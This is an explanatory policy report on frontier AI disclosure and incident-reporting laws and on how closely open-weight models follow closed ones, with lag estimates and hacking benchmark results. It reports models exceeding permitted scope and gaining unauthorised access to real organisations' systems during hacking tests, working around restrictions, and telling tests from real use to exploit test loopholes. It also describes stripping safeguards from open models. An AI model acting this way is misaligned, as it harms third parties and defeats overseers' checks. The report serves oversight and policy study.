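# Frontier AI disclosure and incident reporting as early warning for governments when open models follow

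## What do AI developers know that governments do not?

Frontier AI disclosure means that the companies building the most capable AI models tell governments and the public what those models can do, how the companies tested them, and what went wrong. Disclosure was voluntary for years, but California, New York and Illinois now require parts of it by law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, compares the three laws and groups their requirements under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union has its own rules under its AI Act. All these laws apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Legislators usually identify them by the amount of computation used in training. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

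The case for disclosure and incident reporting laws starts from the fact that, for a while after training a new model, a developer knows things about it that nobody else can find out. How long that lasts depends a good deal on how the developer releases the model.

### Closed and open-weight models

What training produces is a very large file of numbers, the model's parameters or "weights". Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file, and outsiders send requests to a service that the developer or a partner runs. The developer of an open-weight model posts the file for anyone to download. (People often call these models open source, but most of their developers hold back the training code and data.)

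The difference between closed and open-weight models matters most when something goes wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, explains why. The maker of a closed model can watch how people use it, restrict access, or ship a fix to every user at once. The maker of an open-weight model can do none of this for copies already on other people's machines. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take the file down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere.

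Safeguards are also easier to remove from open models. A user can train the model further on harmful examples until it stops refusing, or delete the code that blocks harmful uses. Developers can make this harder by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which can work ten times better than defences added afterwards, according to Bengio and colleagues. It is still uncertain how well any of these methods works against real attackers.

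The same freedom is why people want open-weight models, and it gives governments that worry about these models reasons to want them too. Researchers can examine them directly, a small company can adapt one to a minority language or to legal drafting, and anyone with sensitive data can keep it on their own computers.

Closed models are, on average, more capable than open-weight ones. The open-weight lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. If a closed model first completes a difficult hacking task in spring and an open-weight model does so in autumn, the lag for that task is about half a year. The lag may differ for other tasks. Theft could eliminate it, since someone who stole a closed model's weights could remove the safeguards and use the model without oversight. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew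 of no confirmed theft of this kind.

### What the developer sees first

Before releasing a model, a frontier developer usually tests whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it can act for long without human oversight. The results are at first internal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) collects several that companies chose to publish. In February 2025 OpenAI rated its risk level "medium" for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and model autonomy. Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need a stricter class of safeguards. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an internal alert threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. Outsiders could have guessed some of this by using the products, but they could hardly have known how close each model was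 to its developer's thresholds.

Developers' knowledge of their own models is also limited. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test, so testers can miss a dangerous capability. Developers who share their test results with a government pass on these errors too.

Developers learn about new models by using them as well as testing them. Internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model, often begins well before the public has access. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put the usual head start at weeks or months. They cite Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking-related capabilities that Anthropic had available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Most important for early warning, capabilities useful for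 hacking or for designing biological weapons appear in these internal models first, according to *The Hidden AI Frontier*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

Existing rules are poorly suited to the period when a model is deployed only inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) attributes this to product law, which imposes duties when a product enters the market. An internal model has not entered any market, and its developer may change it faster than it would change a public product. There are also no outside customers or journalists to notice problems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers to report during this period what the model can do, what staff use it for, which safeguards apply, and who in the company is responsible. One common use is automating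 AI research, so internal deployment can also shape the next model.

Once a closed model is on sale, the developer can also see what its customers try to do with it, which nobody else can. After a cyberattack, the victim or the police may find the malicious code, but the developer may have the conversation in which the attacker worked it out. Several companies now publish threat intelligence reports on attempts to misuse their models, and much of the public evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyberattacks comes from the companies' own analyses. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machine, the developer gets no such record.

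Developers also have records of near misses and security failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's model Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An outside partner had built hacking exercises for Claude and told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it online. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January 2026 and came to light only in August, while staff were gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. The company then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. No government could have run that search without the company's records. But Anthropic had held evidence of the fourth case for about seven months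 without noticing it, so developers sometimes have evidence of an incident but would have to look for it to learn what happened.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases in which Claude worked around restrictions or submitted a form it should not have. Anthropic said these cases had minimal real-world impact. Some involved websites of federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. An agency's own logs might show an odd request, but probably not that an AI model had sent it during a test.

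Governments can learn some things by testing models themselves instead of waiting for companies to report them. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and found that the model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute published its findings in August 2026, more than two months before the company published its own analysis. But such testing covers only the models a government gets to test and the questions it thinks to ask, and it does not show how a model behaves in ordinary use inside the company.

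How much more developers know depends on which outsiders they are compared with. In Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a researcher outside the companies judges that their employees know much more about misuse and about the problems that come up in training models to behave as intended. The same researcher hears a reasonable amount informally from staff who want outsiders to be well informed. Officials in Sacramento or Brussels presumably have fewer such contacts. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, is a rough measure of what developers make public, though it is now two years old. It gave 14 major developers average scores for openness of 47% on risks, 31% on what they did to reduce those risks, and 15% on the effects of their models in use.

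### How the knowledge gets out

Governments learn what AI developers know through four channels. Brookings notes that California's SB 53 provides for safety frameworks, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and rules on internal governance.

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for assessing and limiting severe risks. It typically names the capabilities that would worry the developer and the precautions the developer would take if a model acquired them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A government can learn from a framework which capabilities a developer is looking for, but not whether the developer has found them.

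Developers put the findings in a model report, often called a system card, which covers one model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. They usually publish it at release, but did not always do so when only a voluntary pledge committed them to it. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the model's safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

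Incident reports give an authority information about a particular event. The American state laws use the term "critical safety incidents" and the EU uses "serious incidents", with different definitions and deadlines. Aviation and medicine have run similar systems for decades and offer a model, but Bommasani and colleagues found signs of low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines.

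Whistleblowing lets employees report what their company has not disclosed, and the law forbids the employer to retaliate. However, many older laws were written to protect people who report a crime or another breach of law. They may not protect an employee who reports that a developer released a model in violation of its own safety framework, because the developer may not have broken any law.

### The evidence dilemma

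Even if these channels work, a government still has to decide when it knows enough to act. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act early, on limited evidence, may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for good evidence, the harm may happen first. The dilemma is worse than usual for AI because capabilities improve from month to month, while a major law typically takes years.

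Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the California Report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and more contested AI safety bill. The report, published in June 2025, endorsed no particular bill. It proposed that a main purpose of early rules should be to produce evidence, and it called its approach "trust but verify". Developers know their models best, so they would assess the risks and disclose what they find. Independent testers with legal protection, whistleblowers, and a government system for collecting incident reports would provide a check on those disclosures.

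The paper's argument for the second half rests largely on history. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, while paying for public statements that stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent, while the company called such projections speculative. The paper explicitly does not attribute the same motives to AI companies. It argues that an industry can hold the best evidence about its own product and still leave the public misinformed.

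The AI case is harder than tobacco or oil because nobody outside the company can study a model that exists only on its servers. Doctors could study smokers without seeing company files, and academic climate scientists reached projections that matched the oil industry's. Outsiders can freely examine an AI capability once an open-weight model acquires it, but by then anyone who wants to abuse it has the same access.

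Some scholars object that disclosure can become a substitute for change, a problem they call "transparency washing". Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency alone does not repair harm. They propose making as much information as possible public, so that journalists and researchers can use it too, and having a concrete plan for how it will inform later decisions. Without such a plan, the objection seems right.

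SB 53 put much of this into law in 2025. A year later, *Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, restated the argument that companies should design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, government bodies should check the claims, and the accumulated evidence should inform later laws. The earlier report had relied mostly on tests and forecasts, but this one could cite documented events, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases. It also conceded that California still has to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

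The second report is not independent of the first. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the first and helped write the second. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and another contributor has moved to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the incident reports.

"Trust but verify" gives governments time to learn, but it assumes they have that time. The duties fall mainly on developers who keep their models closed and can still restrict or withdraw them. Is it still worth requiring these developers to report if downloadable models with the same abilities follow within months and can't be recalled?

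## Why would warnings keep their value once open models catch up?

The argument for continued value has four premises:

1. The developers with the most money for computing usually build the first model with a new capability.
2. What they find in their own models indicates what other developers, including those who release open weights, will have later.
3. Governments and other defenders can use the time in between to prepare.
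4. Some of what defenders learn stays useful after the open models arrive.

If the premises hold, closed developers should be required to report even if every capability they discover later appears in an open-weight model. But each premise can fail separately. Closed models might predict very well what later open models can do, and the warning would still be worthless if open models caught up too soon or nobody used it.

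### Why the best-funded developers get there first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts from the falling cost of training. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The amount of computation chips could do per dollar had been doubling about every two years, and better algorithms had halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together those rates halve the cost about every six and a half months, which is close to how fast the classifier's training cost fell.

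In symbols, a developer invests *i* dollars. A function *h* converts the dollars into computation, and a function *a* converts the computation into performance:

performance = *a*(*h*(*i*))

AI development becomes more efficient over time, which has two effects. A given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it (the "access effect"), and a given budget buys more performance (the "performance effect"). The same improvement that lets a university group build last year's best model therefore lets the richest company build a better one, so everyone else reaches a level the company has already passed.

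In practice the lead can be wider than this, because the biggest companies have raised their spending faster than others and keep their best algorithms secret. It can also disappear suddenly, because an individual who could never afford to train a model can run one that somebody else has posted or stolen.

Pilz and colleagues point out two exceptions. First, performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Software that reads handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left almost no room for a lead. Second, some dangerous capabilities may not need much computing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. The first premise is therefore fairly safe for general-purpose models but less so for specialised tools in biology. Even where it holds, the company that first has a capability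 may not be the first to notice it, since poor testing can leave users to discover it.

### From closed models to open ones

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, reported in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. The agency advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it against preset thresholds, and then act.

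Much of that evidence would come from closed models. In its *Recommendations* chapter, NTIA treats their capabilities as a "leading indicator" of what open models will be able to do, and gives this as a reason to encourage audits of the most advanced closed models, or to require them where the law allows. It expected similar performance to appear in open models "within months or years", and called the interval the "policymaking runway". Any restriction works best before a capability reaches an open-weight model, because the capability may be impossible to remove afterward. How well closed models predict open ones is an empirical question, and the companies that answered NTIA's consultation disagreed about whether anyone could estimate the interval.

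There is still reason to expect open models to arrive, because the cost of reproducing any fixed level of AI capability keeps falling. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner separates such "fixed-capability targets", like the ability to help a novice hack the power grid, from "frontier targets". The best model of the day, by contrast, keeps getting more expensive to train, so a government that only wants to track the frontier can watch a few giant computing clusters.

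Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch the large stocks, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that trying to indefinitely prevent dangerous AI from spreading would be invasive and fail anyway. But she thinks many open-source advocates stop their reasoning too early when they reach this conclusion, since the dangerous capability is still coming.

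### What defenders can do in the meantime

Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new AI capabilities into defensive software before attackers have them, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing antivirals that work against many viruses, and stockpiling protective equipment. She is not an expert in either field and offers these as sketches.

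*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts such measures by where they interrupt the harm. For example, a criminal might use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can make this harder by hiding staff contact details ("avoidance"). It can train staff to spot the emails and let very few people open sensitive files ("defence"). It can also plant false documents on its servers so that what the criminal steals is worth less ("remedy").

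All these measures work the same way whichever model wrote the email, so a report about a closed model can lead to protection against an open one. Controls on the model itself, such as filters and account bans, become less effective as more people can train or download their own models.

Someone has to get the information to the people who can use it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) adapts a system from cybersecurity, where researchers report a software flaw privately so that the vendor can fix it before the public hears. In the AI version, "finders" report a dangerous capability to a government coordinator, who passes it to "defenders" such as agencies and companies. The defenders hear first, which gives them the most time to respond. A shorter memo by three of the same researchers, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*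 (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), estimates that a coordinating office of 15 people could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year for $8 million.

Companies and governments already share a good deal of information about cyberattacks, but War on the Rocks, a security policy outlet, found no established mechanism for sharing information about biological risks. An agency that receives a warning about a biological capability might not have agreed with anyone on how to respond.

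The interval could also start sooner if companies reported their plans before training. Sixteen companies promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to assess risks before and during training as well as afterwards. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes that companies tell governments when a training run will begin and end, how much computation it will use, and what capabilities they expect. Police and cybersecurity agencies could then prepare for the model's release, and outside testers could keep staff free for the week training ends. Governments could also compare these details and question a developer that reported enormous computation but modest expected capabilities. However, a report made before training is a forecast, so it will be wrong more often than a test result.

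Toner also thinks better forecasting and limited efforts to delay the spread of a particular capability could lengthen the buffer. She limits her argument to misuse, because societies have long experience of adapting to bad actors with better tools but none of adapting to machines that escape human control.

### What lasts and what expires

Some reports about closed models stay useful much longer than others. The knowledge that something is possible lasts longest. Once one developer has shown that a model can find and exploit software flaws without help, hospitals and power companies have to plan for such attacks permanently, no matter whose model an attacker uses.

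Knowledge of which defences work also tends to carry over to open models. If a government learns that screening DNA orders stops would-be attackers who had help from a closed model, the screening should also stop those who had equal help from an open one. This knowledge loses value as attackers adapt, but the release of an open model does not make it useless.

Warnings about how failures begin also keep their value. Three of Claude's four break-ins began when an outside partner accidentally left a hacking exercise online, and anyone who runs such exercises can make the same mistake with any model.

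Knowledge about who is misusing a particular service loses its value once open models catch up. A list of accounts that OpenAI has banned doesn't help against someone running a model on their own computer. Details of how a developer safeguards one model also lose their value, because people can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model of equal ability.

A single report will often contain both details that matter only when a developer filters requests and details that would still matter with an open model. Suppose a developer describes an attacker who disguised malicious requests as harmless ones, got working code, and used it to move through a company's network. The attacker needed the disguise only because the developer was filtering requests. The movement through the network would look much the same with an open model, and other companies should study that part.

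Kraprayoon and colleagues make a related distinction between reports on capabilities, reports on incidents, and information about particular attackers. They would build an early warning system around capabilities, because a capability report can arrive before anyone has been hurt. Their choice seems right on timing, though incident reports are better evidence of how things go wrong in practice.

### Is there enough time?

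Warning time runs from when a government learns of a hazard to when an open-weight model makes that hazard widely available. Response time is how long a government or other defender needs to put a protective measure in place. The measure is ready in time if:

warning time ≥ response time

Warning time is usually shorter than the open-weight lag, because the government rarely learns of a capability on the day it first appears. If a closed model first shows a capability in January, its developer tells the government in March, and an open model matches it in September, the lag is eight months and the warning time is six. That is enough for a software company that needs two months to fix a flaw, but not for a hospital that needs two years to replace old equipment. The hospital's new equipment will still prevent some harm, even though it arrives after the open model.

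The time available to act on a warning looks short. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI*, published by the Brussels think tank CEPS in June 2026, puts the lag at six months and calls it a possible "window for defenders to prepare". IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. Reporting deadlines take up part of that time, and responses aren't getting faster to compensate. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, Claude Mythos Preview and other new frontier models have made finding software flaws much faster but have not sped up repairs. If the same engineers have to fix more flaws, each flaw may wait longer.

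Nobody knows either time in advance. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats both as random. In this model a developer gives selected defenders early access for a fixed period before releasing the weights. The head start counts only if the defenders finish deploying their protection before the release and also before a capable adversary gets an equivalent model some other way, for example by theft. If defenders deploy at an average rate *μ* per year, adversaries find a substitute at a rate *λ*, and the period lasts *τ* years, the probability of success is:

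*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Commey works through a case in which defenders need two years on average (*μ* = 0.5) and adversaries need three months (*λ* = 4). A year of early access then gives defenders an 11% chance of being ready. Unlimited early access would barely help, because the chance can never exceed one in nine. With the paper's baseline values, which are also only illustrative, defenders need about five months and adversaries a little over a year, and the chance rises to about 70%. The head start is a year in both cases, so a government can't judge its value without measuring how fast its defenders move.

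The formula assumes constant rates and a single typical defender, and reality could be worse. Toner worries that several new threats could arrive at once, and that a technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. The second case would leave no warning time.

### What a warning could be worth

A small calculation shows how the premises combine. All the figures in it are invented.

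A developer reports a capability that could cause a $1 billion loss once an open-weight model has it. There is a 0.6 chance that the warning fits the open model, meaning that the model has the capability and people can abuse it in the way the report described. If defenders act on the warning, they reduce the loss by 10%. Reporting costs $5 million.

0.6 × 10% × $1 billion − $5 million = $55 million

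If nobody acts, the warning prevents no loss and the result is minus $5 million.

With these numbers, reporting breaks even if defenders act on one such warning in twelve. Even if only one warning in ten fitted the open model, the net value would be $5 million, as long as defenders acted every time.

Some of the calculation's assumptions are generous. It treats the billion-dollar loss as certain whenever the warning fits. If an attack had only a one in ten chance of happening, the net value would fall from $55 million to $1 million. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the defence, which defenders pay even when the warning is wrong. A cost of $40 million would reduce the original $55 million to $15 million. The 10% should include only what defenders do because of the warning, since a hospital that was going to replace its software anyway gains nothing from hearing about the new capability.

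However, the calculation leaves out any harm the report helps prevent while only closed models have the capability. It also assumes that the warning is useful only once, although a lesson about what AI can do may apply to many later models.

### Objections

Reporting duties can seem unfair because they fall on a few visible companies, while the open-weight developers who follow them may report nothing. Belfield replies that the burden is small, because the companies already have the information and the paperwork costs little next to a training run. Kraprayoon and colleagues expected most reports to come from only five to ten companies, all with the resources to comply. Those companies also tend to encounter new capabilities first, which is a reason to pick them. The fairness complaint still has some merit, because in the example above the developer pays part of the $5 million while hospitals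 and banks benefit. That is a common reason to make something a legal duty, but also a reason to keep the duty cheap.

Disclosure could also tell rivals what they can build. That knowledge lasts for them too, and a competitor or hostile state that learns of a success knows where to spend its money. Belfield proposes publishing limited information and giving the rest only to trusted recipients such as the home government. For instance, a company could state publicly that its security is adequate and describe the measures in private. The Georgetown research centre CSET suggests that the US government might want "strategic ambiguity" about frontier capabilities while policymakers work out a response. But it also sees strong reasons for publishing even fairly sensitive information, because outside groups could then help and other countries would have less cause for suspicion.

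Secrecy also means fewer defenders get the warning. Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose members included Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. CEPS objects that these companies were already large enough to be included, and reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks asking to join. Secrecy is much easier to justify for technical details than for the existence of a capability, which customers will often discover anyway once the model is on sale.

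The next hazard may first appear at a developer no law covers, perhaps a foreign laboratory or a small team with a biological design tool. The hazard might not involve a new model. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, expects the next big disruption to come from a "harness", the software around a model that gives it tools and a workflow, and thinks defenders who fixate on the newest model are watching the wrong thing.

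O'Brien and colleagues have a partial answer, because their finders include independent researchers and government testers. In one of their examples, an open-source biological design tool improves until it gives real help in designing pathogens, while governments follow its progress and gradually develop countermeasures. This plan is sensible but depends on outsiders looking for the hazard, which a reporting duty on frontier developers does nothing to ensure. Such a duty is still useful if it brings only some hazards to light, provided that officials don't take a lack of reports to mean there is no danger.

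The strongest objection is that society can become more resilient without any reports from developers. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* When worms began to spread across the internet, they note, companies improved their software, patched it faster and paid people to report flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers. These defenses work wherever a risk comes from and impose no costs on AI companies.

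Many measures are worth taking whatever the latest model can do, such as replacing hospital software that has known flaws. Developers' reports matter more for expensive, specific defences, where a government has to choose which to pay for first. The appendix to NTIA's report contains a template for such choices, using the risk that AI helps someone make a weapon. Officials would ask how much training a person still needs with a model's help, and how easily that person could buy the materials. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it with materials from a supplier under no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the work took a doctorate and the supplier were heavily regulated, the government could choose not to add restrictions. Officials would need tests of the most advanced models to find out how much training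 a person still needs.

Kapoor and Narayanan also want governments to "build early warning systems" as part of resilience, and they count transparency among the points on which they agree with people who favour much stronger intervention.

### What defenders of open models want

Some of the firmest opponents of restricting open models accept a version of the warning argument. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, calls for governments to permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on good evidence of an unacceptable risk. It warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers and small businesses "must rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". On similar grounds, the advocacy group Public Knowledge praised NTIA's decision against restrictions, writing that open models "encourage dynamic competition,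 inclusive innovation, and vital access".

The AI Frontiers commentary would support, if necessary, requiring frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government testers, and document why they decided to release. It argues that there are few good public-interest objections to this much transparency, and that an "early 'heads up'" would help governments avoid "overbroad or reactive intervention". On this view, a warning protects open development because a government taken by surprise is more likely to impose bans.

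Supporters of openness also see open models as part of the response. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that releasing weights puts capable tools "directly in the hands of defenders", who can build local protections without waiting for a central provider. Commey argues that a state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal a closed model or buy access through intermediaries, while a small hospital can't. Keeping the model closed could then delay the hospital more than the attacker it should fear.

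Commey does not conclude that developers should release everything. Petty criminals have few other ways to get such a model, so a release helps them far more than it helps a state agency, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. In the paper's simulations, each of four policies, from permanent control to release with minimal restrictions, is best under some assumptions.

Early warning matters more to a hospital that has no access to the closed model than to Amazon or Apple. Until an open model arrives, a report from the developer may be the hospital's only way to learn what is coming. Afterwards, the hospital can use the open model to look for the weaknesses the report described, but so can an attacker, and the hospital still has to fix them.

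## How well do closed models foretell what open models will do?

NTIA's consultation did not settle how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Several groups have since estimated the lag, and most of their recent estimates fall between three and eight months. The groups measure somewhat different things, though, and the estimated lag for a single model can vary more than threefold depending on the test.

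### Measuring the lag

The simplest way to measure the lag between closed and open models is to take an open model's score on a test, find the first closed model that scored as high, and count the time between the two releases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking in July 2026. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so the lag was four months.

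A single test may happen to suit one model, so other researchers combine many tests into an index. Using such an index, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open model lagged the world's best model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them from many random resamples of the test results and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag was six months.

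It is also possible to compare the length of the tasks that models complete. The evaluator METR estimates the longest task a model can finish half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trend lines to METR's data and puts open models about 4.4 months behind. Task length for closed models has been doubling every 5.5 months, so with that lag they can handle tasks longer by a factor of

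2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Task length has been doubling faster for open models than for closed ones, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Planning on this would be unwise, because the average lag reported by Epoch rose slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026.

### Why the methods disagree

How far DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, lags behind closed models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and gets a lag of 2.2 months. On AISI's short hacking tasks, V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed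 models at hacking even when it was new.

Public tests also understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyses 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions anyone can see and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers train more aggressively for public tests, and says its own four-month estimate may be too low partly for this reason.

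The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. DeepSeek V3 was almost ten months behind when it came out in December 2024, according to the Artificial Analysis comparison. The LessWrong analysis puts the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its next model, R1. Both can be true because one strong release can remove most of the lag at once. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, also describes a gap that widens and narrows in cycles.

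With every method, researchers can only calculate a lag for abilities that open models have already matched. If closed models gained an ability in April and no open model has it by July, the lag is at least three months and could be three years. AISI therefore warned that its July figures did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability it had seen in April in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

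### The newest estimates

The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, in which the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) counted how many days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. By his count, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind, so even a very rich company's open model can trail the best one by months.

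The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements, estimated in April that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that estimate and argues that it may no longer hold after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists Epoch's separate figures for particular skills.

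| Source | Date (2026) | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, reported by Axios | April | DeepSeek's newest model | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | General index | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Task length | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Hacking index | 6–7 months |
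| Raschka | December | General scores | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

A government worried about cyberattacks should use the lag estimates for hacking, which are mostly longer than the general ones. But AISI's estimate for hacking had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so this lag has been shrinking. Epoch's October estimate came out about a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Tests of hacking ability

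AISI's 70 short tasks range from those suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to those that need an expert with ten years' experience. Models get five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched the closed models of four months earlier at every difficulty level.

AISI also runs a longer exercise called "The Last Ones", in which a model must break through a simulated company network of about 20 computers in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such exercises and cannot always tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The network also has no defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so the results probably overstate what either open or closed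 models could do against a well-run company.

CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code and measures how far a model gets towards taking control. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

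K3 did better on the network exercise. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven attempts out of ten. For an attacker who can keep trying, K3's lower success rate may mostly mean paying for more attempts.

General rankings would have given the wrong impression of K3. Axios reported that K3 had beaten Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences between answers. An earlier CAISI evaluation found a similar mismatch in Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. K2 Thinking scored 89.3% on a broad test of knowledge, close to GPT-5's 89.8%, but only 40.0% on a set of hacking challenges, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Open models have usually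 been further behind in hacking, but OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 49.5% on the same challenges, narrowly beating Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.

An open model can be dangerous even when it trails closed models. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. Mozilla publishes the code for a fix before it ships the update, so attackers can study it to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 produced attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each, even though Epoch had put it six to seven months behind the best closed models.

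All these results concern hacking, and AISI warns against using them to draw conclusions about other abilities. The lag could be shorter in biology, where specialised tools need less computing power, or longer if open-weight developers filter dangerous material out of their training data. To find out, a government would need to give open and closed models the same biological tests, with the closed models' safeguards switched off.

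### Kimi K3.1 Pro

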